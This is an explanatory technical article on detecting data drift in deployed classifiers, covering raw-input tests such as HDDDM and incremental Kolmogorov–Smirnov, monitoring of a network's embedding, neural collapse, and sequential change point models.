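# Detecting drift in a classifier's learned representation: embedding-based and clustering-based monitoring

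## What is drift, and what is a classifier's embedding?

Drift is a change, since training, in the data that reaches a deployed machine-learning model. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples labeled with their correct class. After training, the classifier stays the same while its inputs keep changing, so its accuracy can fall without any error message. One family of detection methods checks for drift in the classifier's embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each input before it produces an answer.

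### Encoder and embedding

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. It is convenient to cut the sequence near the end. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2021), in *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, write the part before the cut as an encoder $f_e$ and the part after it as a small classification network $f_c$:

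$$e = f_e(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(f_c(e)).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $e$ is its embedding, which is usually much shorter than $x$. The softmax function converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can serve as class probabilities.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, amounts to 150,528 numbers. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reduces these to an embedding of 512 numbers, which is the last layer's only input. For each class, the last layer uses 512 weights and one offset to compute a weighted sum, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. With ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 learned numbers, compared with about eleven million in the encoder.

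### What changes when data drift

Write $y$ for the correct label of an input $x$. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P_{t_0}(x,y) \neq P_{t_1}(x,y)$. Since

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y|x) = P(y)\,P(x|y),$$

the change may lie in $P(x)$, meaning how often each sort of input turns up, in $P(y|x)$, meaning which label goes with a given input, or in $P(y)$, the share of each class.

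One example from the survey covers all of these. A reader looking for a new apartment wants property news sorted by relevance, with articles on dwelling houses counted as relevant and those on holiday homes as irrelevant. If a new editor changes the writing style, $P(x)$ changes while the reader's interests stay the same. If a crisis produces more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, $P(y)$ changes. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep arriving but their labels swap, so $P(y|x)$ changes.

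These changes are less separate than the example suggests, because a change in class shares alone alters $P(y|x)$ wherever the classes overlap, and it usually alters $P(x)$ as well. Suppose an article's wording is twice as common among relevant articles as among irrelevant ones. When half of all articles are relevant, Bayes' rule makes this one relevant with probability 2/3. When only a fifth are, the probability drops to 1/3.

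Drift also varies in speed. In an example from Gama and colleagues, replacing a sensor in a chemical plant with one that has a different calibration causes sudden drift. A sensor that slowly wears out produces a long series of intermediate distributions. A reader whose interest moves to holiday homes, but who often returns to earlier interests, produces a mixture of old and new data in changing proportions. Papers use different names for the slow forms. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls the mixture "gradual" and the smooth transition "incremental", but the journal version, *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024), calls the mixture "incremental". Castellani and colleagues call any smooth transition gradual, which is good enough for most purposes. Speed matters for monitoring because slow drift makes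 consecutive batches of data look nearly alike, even when the total change since training is large.

### Real, virtual and harmful drift

The usual names for kinds of drift are "real" and "virtual", but authors use them in incompatible ways. In the strict sense, real drift is a change in $P(y|x)$, and virtual drift is a change in $P(x)$ that leaves $P(y|x)$ unchanged. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) still use these definitions in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Their example of real drift is new strains of an illness changing what a set of symptoms indicates, and their example of virtual drift is a weather model trained on autumn data starting to receive winter data. Gama and colleagues collect several older meanings of "virtual", including one that is nearly the opposite, a change in the data that does move the decision boundary. In their introduction, Castellani and colleagues distinguish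 the two kinds by which distribution changed, but in their abstract they call drift real if it affects classification performance and virtual if it does not.

The two definitions differ because a change in $P(x)$ alone can lower a classifier's accuracy. Suppose seedlings in a greenhouse survive at temperatures between 5 and 30 °C and die outside that range. A classifier trained on summer readings, spread evenly from 20 to 40 °C, gets every case right with the rule "below 30, it survives". In winter the readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 °C. The biology has not changed, so $P(y|x)$ is the same and the drift is purely virtual. Yet the rule is now wrong for every reading below 5 °C, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

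Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, explain such cases by separating the true boundary between classes from the boundary that the classifier learned. Virtual drift doesn't change the true boundary, but it can bring in inputs from regions where the learned boundary is wrong. After running two adaptive classifiers on synthetic streams, they concluded that both virtual and real drift lower accuracy, and that the drop from virtual drift probably resembles the drop from mild real drift. The learned boundary can also be wrong in regions that the training data covered thinly, where a model may have only a rough boundary, according to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026).

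Drift can also raise accuracy. If the class a classifier assigns to certain inputs used to be correct 70% of the time and is now correct 90% of the time, $P(y|x)$ has changed and accuracy on those inputs has risen.

We therefore need a separate term, harmful drift, for any drift that lowers the deployed classifier's accuracy, whichever distribution changed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) defines a harmful shift as one that increases the model's error in production. Its formal definition requires the average error so far to exceed the error on the original data by more than a chosen margin, so someone has to decide how large a loss justifies an alarm. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the classifier. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates this with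 two classifiers trained on different views of the same data, where the same shift leaves the first unaffected and makes the second fail completely. In the greenhouse example, a classifier that had learned both temperature limits would have lost no accuracy in winter.

### Monitoring without labels

Harmful drift is fairly easy to detect with fresh labels, because one can count the classifier's errors. The Drift Detection Method, which Sethi and Kantardzic describe, tracks the error rate $p$ and its standard deviation $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ after $n$ inputs, and stores both values from when $p+s$ was lowest. It signals drift once the current $p+s$ reaches the stored error rate plus three times the stored standard deviation. For example, if $p+s$ was lowest after 1,000 inputs, with an error rate of 10%, the stored $s$ is about 0.95 percentage points and the method signals drift when $p+s$ reaches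 about 12.8%.

Once a classifier is deployed, labels tend to be late, expensive or absent. A credit-scoring model predicts whether somebody will repay, and the answer may take years. Even when a person could label each input immediately, there may be too many to label. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a hate-speech classifier on Twitter, when users posted about 500 million tweets a day. Labelling just 0.5% of them, at one dollar per 50 tweets, would cost $50,000 a day and occupy about 350 people for twelve hours.

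Monitoring methods differ in when they need labels. Supervised monitoring uses them throughout operation. Unsupervised monitoring uses none and compares only the inputs. Semi-supervised monitoring, which Castellani and colleagues use, takes advantage of the training labels but needs few or no labels during operation. An embedding suits this approach because the encoder has already learned from the training labels.

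Most monitors that run without fresh labels follow a scheme that Hinder and colleagues divide into four stages. First, the monitor selects its data, typically a reference sample that represents normal conditions and a window of recent inputs. The reference can stay fixed, grow, or slide along behind the window. Second, it reduces each sample to a descriptor, such as a histogram or a mean. Third, it computes the distance between the two descriptors. Fourth, to decide whether to raise an alarm, it either converts that distance into a p-value (the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing had changed) or checks whether it exceeds a threshold derived from past distances.

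A long window can reveal a small change, but after a sudden drift it still contains mostly old data for a while, which delays detection. Amoukou and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how much data they will need to detect a given shift, and that testing repeatedly as data arrive requires a correction that reduces sensitivity. Without a correction, a test at the 5% level applied to 100 separate windows will produce about five false alarms when there is no drift.

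A two-sample test controls how often alarms occur when both samples come from the same distribution. When harmless drift occurs, the test correctly detects a difference, but an operator who wanted to know about lost accuracy still gets a false alarm. No statistical correction removes this problem, and more data make it worse because a larger window exposes smaller harmless changes.

### Two monitors of raw inputs

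Two unsupervised detectors recur as standard baselines in this literature. Both work on the input features, the individual numbers that make up $x$.

The first comparison method is the Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method (HDDDM), from 2011. Ditzler and Polikar, in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, build a histogram of each feature for the new batch and for the reference data, with about $\sqrt{N}$ bins for a batch of $N$ inputs. If $p_{k,i}$ and $q_{k,i}$ are the shares of the two samples that fall in bin $i$ of feature $k$, the distance over $d$ features is

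$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_{k,i}}-\sqrt{q_{k,i}}\right)^2}.$$

It ranges from 0 for identical histograms to $\sqrt{2}$ for histograms with no overlap. A feature whose values shift from an even split over two bins to a 90/10 split contributes 0.46. If nine other features don't change, the average across all ten is 0.046.

HDDDM tests how much this distance changes from one batch to the next. It signals drift when the size of the change exceeds the mean size of such changes since the last alarm by a chosen number of standard deviations. A distance that climbs by the same small step at every batch therefore rarely triggers an alarm. After an alarm, the new batch becomes the reference; otherwise, the method merges the batch into the existing reference.

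Ditzler and Polikar assumed labelled batches and ran the test on each class separately. They tried it on a checkerboard pattern that rotated at known moments, with the threshold set one standard deviation above the mean, and detected 97% of the changes in one class and 94% in the other. The test needed labels to detect these changes because the rotation does not alter the combined inputs of the two classes. Later users mostly drop the labels. For example, Castellani and colleagues run HDDDM on an unlabelled sliding window and compare the distance itself with a threshold.

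The incremental Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (IKS) comes from dos Reis, Flach and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single quantity. For every value $v$ it takes the share of each sample at or below $v$, and its statistic $D$ is the largest gap between those shares. With sample sizes $n$ and $m$, the test rejects the hypothesis of a common distribution if

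$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

where $c(\alpha)$ depends only on the significance level $\alpha$. At the level of 0.001 that dos Reis and colleagues chose, two samples of 100 must show a gap of about 0.28; for two samples of 1,000, about 0.09 is enough.

To monitor a stream, the method keeps, for each feature, a fixed reference set from the classifier's training data and an equal-sized window of the latest values. Every new input updates the windows and triggers one test per feature, and a single rejection counts as drift. The contribution named in the title is speed, which comes from storing both samples in order in a randomised search tree. Adding or removing a value then takes time proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and reading off $D$ takes constant time. For streams of 10,000 values and windows of 1,000, the incremental version took 0.04 seconds, compared with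 5.3 seconds for the standard test.

Neither method uses any information about the classifier. HDDDM gives every feature the same weight, and IKS can raise an alarm when only one feature changes. If a loan classifier takes the applicant's browser version as an input but gives it a weight of zero, a browser update can trigger an IKS alarm without changing any decisions. False alarms also become more likely as the number of features grows. With 100 independent features, each tested at the 0.001 level, the chance of at least one rejection at a given moment is nearly 10% even without drift. Sethi and Kantardzic, as well as Castellani and colleagues, criticise raw-input monitors for not accounting for what the classifier uses. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that monitor tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to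 classify new tables of data without retraining.

The experiments of dos Reis and colleagues suggest that testing each input feature for drift can use labels unnecessarily. One of their streams records hourly bicycle rentals, where season and weather keep changing the inputs. Alarms from the feature-by-feature test triggered retraining so often that a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) used 98% of all labels. When they applied the test to the classifier's own probability estimates instead, it used 75% and was no less accurate, at 70.9% against 70.6%. On four of the other five datasets, however, accuracy was between 0.5 and 3 points lower when they tested the probability estimates.

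For decision trees, a more direct remedy is to test only the features the tree splits on. A neural network has no such list of features, because its first layers mix the inputs together.

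## Why can a monitor on the embedding ignore changes the classifier does not use?

A monitor on the embedding receives only $e = f_e(x)$, so a change in the inputs can affect it only by changing $e$. For example, the loan classifier gives the applicant's browser version a weight of zero, so two applications that differ only in browser version have the same embedding. A browser update that changes nothing else leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged, so any test on the embeddings raises alarms as often as it would without the update, however large the window.

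The classifier computes its class probabilities from $e$ alone, so information that the encoder discards cannot influence a decision either. This is why a monitor on the embedding can be quiet about harmless drift without anyone listing the relevant features. (Some changes that do lower accuracy can also leave the embeddings' distribution intact, a problem for a later section.)

### The data-processing inequality

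Real encoders rarely discard a feature completely, so we need a version of the argument that deals in degrees. Let $Q$ be the distribution of reference inputs, $P$ that of new inputs, and $r(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ the ratio of their densities. A large family of measures of the difference between $P$ and $Q$, the f-divergences, has the form

$$D_\varphi(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\varphi(r(x))\right],$$

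where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. Choosing $\varphi(r) = r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other choices give the total variation distance and the squared Hellinger distance. If $P_e$ and $Q_e$ are the corresponding distributions of embeddings, the data-processing inequality states that

$$D_\varphi(P_e\,\|\,Q_e) \le D_\varphi(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The inequality follows from grouping inputs that share an embedding. The density ratio of the two embedding distributions at $e$ is the average of $r(x)$ over the group with embedding $e$, weighted by $Q$. By Jensen's inequality, applying a convex function to an average never gives more than averaging the function's values. The two sides are equal if $r(x)$ is constant within every group, which means that the embedding preserves everything that distinguishes new inputs from old ones. The left side is zero if the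 average ratio is one in every group, even if individual ratios differ a lot.

The inequality does not apply to every number a monitor might compute. For example, multiplying all embeddings by ten makes the distance between two mean embeddings ten times as large without adding any information.

### A two-feature example

Suppose an input has two independent, normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1. The class depends only on $x_1$. Later, the mean of $x_2$ moves from 0 to 2.

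For two normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\delta$ apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Here $x_2$ moves by 2 and has variance 1, so the divergence between inputs is $4/2 = 2$. If the encoder keeps only $x_1$, the divergence between embeddings is 0. If a slightly imperfect encoder computes $e = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$, the mean of $e$ moves by 0.2, its variance is 1.01, and the divergence is $0.04/2.02 \approx 0.02$. This is about a hundredth of the divergence between inputs. If $x_1$ had moved by 2 instead, the divergence between embeddings would have been $4/2.02 \approx 1.98$, about 1% less than between inputs.

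A monitor can still detect the small leak if its window is large enough. When it compares the mean of $n$ embeddings with a precisely known reference mean, a shift of 0.2 is about $0.2\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. That is 1 standard error for a window of 25 inputs, 2 for 100 (just enough for significance at the 5% level) and 6.3 for 1,000. On $x_2$ itself, a single input would already be two standard errors from the reference mean on average.

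The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs more data but has the same weakness. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of $e$ is 0.079. At the 0.001 level, the threshold is 0.087 for two samples of 1,000 and 0.062 for two samples of 2,000, so the test probably won't raise an alarm at the smaller window size but probably will when the window is doubled. The encoder's protection against irrelevant changes therefore depends on the window size.

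Whether such an alarm is false depends on where the decision boundary is. If the classifier assigns the positive class whenever $e > 0$, the boundary is where inputs are densest, and the leak raises the share of positive decisions from 50% to 58%. An operator would want to know about that. If the boundary is at $e = 4$, the leak changes fewer than one decision in ten thousand, but the test statistic is the same.

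### How training on labels removes irrelevant variation

An encoder need not discard irrelevant features, because the last layer can ignore them. Training on labels still favours discarding them, as a simplified model common in theoretical work shows. The model treats the embedding of each training example as a free variable instead of the output of an encoder. For a fixed last layer, the usual training loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class) is a convex function of the embedding. By Jensen's inequality, moving all embeddings of a class to their mean therefore never raises the average loss. If training also penalises the squared length of embeddings, the move lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty. In this model, the best embedding therefore contains only the label.

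Trained networks can come close to this. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They called the result neural collapse and defined it by four properties:

- Within each class, the embeddings converge to the class mean.
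- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long, with equal angles between them. For $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the widest separation possible.
- The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

For monitoring, the convergence within classes matters most. The usual measure is $\frac{1}{C}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread within classes with the spread between them and approaches zero under collapse. A completely collapsed embedding takes only $C$ different values, one per class. A new camera or background could then affect it only by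 moving inputs from one class to another, so the monitor could detect only changes in the shares of predicted classes.

Theory has since moved from free embeddings to realistic networks. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when these two architectures are trained with a penalty on large weights, every optimal solution is approximately collapsed once the network is deep enough, and that the approximation improves with depth. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches an optimal solution. For a three-layer network, *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) shows that gradient training reaches solutions in which variation within classes vanishes. When the classes are well separated, the error on new data vanishes too.

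Ordinary networks collapse to very different degrees. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about $10^{-4}$ on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on their subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires prolonged training after the training error reaches zero, although the trend toward it appears earlier.

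*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text benchmarks. Even after more than three times as many steps, the measure did not approach zero. But the image embeddings had 100,352 numbers, equal to ResNet-50's 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions. The network normally averages over positions before its last layer, so some of the measured variation may never reach the classifier.

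A monitor must work on new data, where collapse is weaker. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 whose embeddings collapse on the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but not on the test images. More training data should narrow the difference. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) derives a bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training sample and that of the whole population, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$ for $n_c$ examples per class. Until the gap is negligible, reference statistics should come from held-out data, because normal new inputs would look like drift when compared with collapsed training embeddings.

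Even strong collapse leaves usable information in the embedding. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the standard measures indicated collapse. They then split each merged class in two with unsupervised clustering and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to predict the resulting ten labels. It identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The structure within the merged classes remained after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

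The variation that separated airplanes from dogs was tiny compared with the distance between merged classes, but it was still present. If dogs gradually replaced airplanes in such a classifier's inputs, the correct answers would stay the same, but a monitor sensitive to small distances could still raise an alarm. A monitor that only measures distances on the scale of the gaps between classes probably would not. How much an operator benefits from the encoder's invariance therefore depends on the choice of test.

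### Embeddings trained without labels

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into an embedding and then reconstructs the input. Its training objective favors keeping whatever varies most, regardless of the labels. If the irrelevant feature $x_2$ in the example above had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a linear autoencoder with a one-number embedding would reconstruct the inputs best by keeping $x_2$ and dropping $x_1$. A monitor on that embedding would react to irrelevant changes and miss all the relevant ones.

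Contrastive training without labels typically teaches an encoder to embed two altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. The encoder therefore tends to discard whatever the alterations change, such as framing or colour, whether or not a given classifier relies on it.

Castellani and colleagues argue that detectors built on autoencoders and contrastive embeddings react to virtual drift for this reason, though they ran neither in their experiments. They did run the histogram-based detector HDDDM both on raw inputs and on a classifier's three-number embedding. To simulate harmless drift, they corrupted the quarter of the features that carried the least information about the class. On a wine dataset, where the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100%, HDDDM on raw inputs raised a false alarm in all ten runs, for both sudden and gradual corruption. On the embedding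 of an ordinarily trained classifier it did so in five runs for sudden corruption and seven for gradual. On a synthetic dataset with gradual corruption, the counts were nine for raw inputs and four for the embedding. Ten runs are few, but the pattern fits the theory: an ordinary embedding reduces false alarms without eliminating them. (Castellani and colleagues also propose a modified training objective that draws each class closer together.)

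Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested for shifts in the embeddings of different encoders using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from the similarities between pairs of points. When they simulated a drop in the proportion of women from 44% to 25% in one chest X-ray dataset, the test failed to detect the change in the pneumonia classifier's own embedding, even with large samples. The test did much better with encoders trained without labels, detecting on average 85% of all the shifts in patients' sex with 250 images and 100% with 1,000.

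Roschewitz and colleagues want to detect any shift, so they recommend the label-free encoders. An operator who wants alarms only when accuracy falls might prefer that a monitor on the classifier's embedding raises no alarm, provided that the classifier is equally accurate for women and men. The detection rates alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

### Early layers, the last hidden layer or the output

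Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between old and new data can shrink but not grow at each step from the raw input through the early layers to the last hidden layer, the class probabilities and the predicted class. Label-driven collapse is also strongest near the end of the network, though earlier work cited in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found a weaker form in intermediate layers. A monitor on a later layer should therefore respond less to irrelevant changes, but it may also miss important ones.

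The output layer can discard much of the information in the embedding. With ten classes, ResNet-18's probabilities depend only on the nine differences between class scores, so at least 503 of the embedding's 512 directions have no effect on any probability. A change along those directions can trigger an alarm on the embedding while every prediction stays the same.

The mammography experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They changed the mix of scanners and tested 250 examinations at a time. A test on the output probabilities detected 25% of these shifts, while tests on embeddings, including the classifier's own, detected at least 80%, except when the encoder had random weights. For changes in how common a disease was, the output test was clearly the best, and tests on embeddings found fewer than half of the shifts on average, even with 1,000 images.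 Part of the difference may come from the tests themselves, since the researchers used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the probabilities and MMD on the embeddings.

Moving further back from the output tends to increase sensitivity to changes in the image itself. *MAGDiff* (2023) describes a detector based on the activations of a chosen layer and compares it with a test on the output probabilities, using image corruptions such as noise and blur. The values are the average percentage of shifts detected:

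| Place of monitoring | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 25.1 | 46.2 |
| Last dense layer | 51.9 | 44.9 |
| Second-last dense layer | 53.0 | 47.6 |
| Third-last dense layer | 56.4 | 53.7 |

The trend does not continue all the way to the input. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) compares how well features from different layers of a network that outlines lung lesions separate normal from shifted scans. It measures this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For scans from other datasets, features from the middle of the network reached 0.96 and those from its first block 0.81. For artificially distorted scans, the middle reached 0.86 and the first block 0.21. The first block contains at least as much information as the middle, so its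 lower scores must come from how the detector used that information.

A monitor on a late layer can still detect some changes that start at the sensor. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021), one corruption of handwritten characters significantly altered the distribution of activations in all layers of a network. Retraining only the first layer returned the activations in later layers to normal.

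The last hidden layer is a common compromise. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman (2020) monitors the layer just before the class output. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) applies MMD to the deployed model's embedding and also tracks the average uncertainty of its output probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues combined the output probabilities with a label-free embedding. With 1,000 images, the combination had a detection rate above 80% for nearly every type of shift they tried, but it is meant to catch harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

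### Why fewer dimensions can make a test more powerful

Suppose a test knows the old and new distributions in advance. If every layer loses information, this ideal test detects at least as much from the raw inputs as from anything computed from them. A practical test may not, because it has to search for the difference between the distributions, and each extra dimension adds noise to the search.

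Suppose one feature's mean shifts by 0.2, all features are independent with variance 1, and the window holds 400 inputs. The shift is then four standard errors. If the test adds up the squared standardised means of all features, the shift raises the total by 16 on average. With 10 features, the total has a standard deviation of about 4.5 when nothing has changed, so an increase of 16 stands out. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is about 141, so the same increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and shifted distributions is the same in both cases.

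Testing each feature separately is better at detecting a change confined to one feature, but it needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 5% overall. The chance of detecting this shift falls from 88% with 10 features to 29% with 10,000. HDDDM averages over features, which also dilutes such a change. An encoder that kept only the changed feature would avoid this dilution.

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton measured the trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with simulated noise, image distortions, adversarial changes and missing classes. They applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to each dimension and a chi-squared test to the predicted class. The table gives the proportion of shifts detected at three sample sizes.

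| What the test compares | Dimensions | 50 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components | 32 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Output probabilities | 10 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The output probabilities did best at all three sample sizes, with far fewer dimensions than the pixels. Compressing further, to only the predicted class, did worse than no compression. The principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, matched or slightly beat the pixels in smaller samples. They fell behind with 10,000 inputs, when noise mattered less and the lost information mattered more.

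Some of the gain does not depend on labels. When Rabanser and colleagues used MMD instead, an autoencoder with random, untrained weights gave the best representation. With 50 inputs, it detected 40% of shifts, compared with 22% for raw pixels. So a higher detection rate on an embedding is not by itself evidence that the encoder has learned which changes matter.

A powerful test on a compact representation does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones either. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from angles between 0° and 175° and tested it on the remaining angles. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

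## How can average embeddings reveal drift without too many false alarms?

Tests on high-dimensional embeddings need large samples, so one approach is to summarise each batch of inputs in a single number. Parijat Dube and Eitan Farchi did this for image classifiers in *Automated detection of drift in deep learning based classifiers using network embeddings* (2020). They tested the resulting series of numbers after every new batch, without correcting for the repeated testing. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi then replaced the test with a sequential one, which is designed for data that arrive over time.

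### From a batch of images to one number

The monitor first averages the last-hidden-layer embeddings of all training images, which takes a full pass through the training set. Call this average $u$. New images arrive in batches of 16, and the monitor averages their embeddings into a vector $v$. It then measures how far $v$ is from $u$, using one of two quantities:

$$d_{\cos} = 1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i \bar v_i\log\frac{\bar v_i}{\bar u_i}.$$

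The first is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares probability distributions, so $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages rescaled to add up to one. Neither depends on the vectors' lengths, so both would stay the same if all new embeddings shrank by half.

Even a normal batch has a divergence above zero, because the average embedding of 16 images never exactly matches the training mean. Drift therefore appears as a change in the typical size of the divergence.

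The divergence responds slowly when drift is gradual. Suppose the training images and the images of a new category have average embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other. If a tenth of a batch comes from the new category, the cosine distance, ignoring noise, is only 0.006. It reaches 0.05 at a quarter, 0.29 at a half and 1 when the whole batch is new. Ordinary variation between batches can easily hide the small increases early in a gradual drift.

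Dube and Farchi originally compared each batch with the one before it. A sudden switch from animals to plants then produces one large divergence, followed by small ones as the monitor compares plants with plants. A slow switch may produce no large divergence. Comparing every batch with the fixed training average keeps the divergence high for as long as the drift lasts.

### The sliding Mann–Whitney test

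To decide whether the divergences have changed, Dube and Farchi used the Mann–Whitney test to compare the latest 20 with the 20 before them. The test forms all 400 pairs of one older and one newer value and counts the pairs in which the newer value is larger. Without drift, the expected count is 200, with a standard deviation of about 37. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of no change if the count is at least 273 or at most 127. The test uses only the order of the values, so it makes no assumption about their distribution.

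The window also determines how fast the test can react. Suppose drift is sudden and every divergence after it is larger than every divergence before it. Each drifted batch in the newer half then raises the expected count by 10, so the count typically passes 273 after seven or eight batches. Forty batches after the change, the window contains only drifted data and the expected count is back at 200, so an operator who missed the earlier alarms would not get another.

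### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Without drift, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm, because the chance of none is $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$.

A monitor that tests after every batch reuses most of its data, so its tests are not independent. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi simulated a simple case. They drew 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and tested whether the mean differed from 0 after the 20th value, after the 21st, and so on up to the 100th. This makes 81 tests of a hypothesis that is always true. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times for several significance levels:

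| Level of each test | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 23.0% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Average number of rejections | 4.08 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

If the 81 tests at the 5% level were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98.4%. Overlap reduces it to 23% because false rejections come in clusters. The average of 4.08 rejections per run is about what 81 tests at 5% should produce, but the 23% of runs with false alarms average about 18 each. If testing continued without end, however, every run would eventually produce a false alarm.

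The Bonferroni correction, the standard correction for multiple tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here it would require a significance level of 0.0006 for each test. The table suggests that about 0.007 would be enough, so the correction reduces sensitivity unnecessarily. It also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a deployed monitor has no planned end.

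Dube and Farchi's original rule required five rejections before declaring drift. This reduces false alarms, but we can't tell directly by how much, because consecutive windows share 39 of their 40 values and one false rejection tends to be followed by others.

### The change point model

The replacement is the change point model, a method from industrial quality control. Ross (2015), in *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R*, describes the method and a software package for it. After each new value $x_t$, here the divergence of batch $t$, the method splits the whole history at every possible point $k$ into an earlier part and a later part. For each split it computes a two-sample statistic $\tilde D_{k,t}$. It standardises this with the mean $\mu_{k,t}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,t}$ that the statistic would have without any change, and keeps the largest result:

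$$D_t = \max_{1<k<t}\left|\frac{\tilde D_{k,t}-\mu_{k,t}}{\sigma_{k,t}}\right|.$$

If $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $h_t$, the method raises an alarm and estimates that the change began at the split with the largest statistic. An operator can use this estimate to decide which batches to inspect first. The IBM researchers chose the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which Ross and Adams had built into the change point model in 2012. This statistic adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes only the largest gap.

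The correction for repeated testing is in the thresholds. They satisfy

$$P(D_t > h_t \mid \text{no change and no earlier alarm}) = \alpha$$

at every step. The thresholds rise with $t$, since a longer history offers more splits and therefore more chances of a large statistic. No formula for them is known in general, so Ross computed them by simulation and stored them in tables. For statistics that use only the order of the values, one table works for any continuous distribution.

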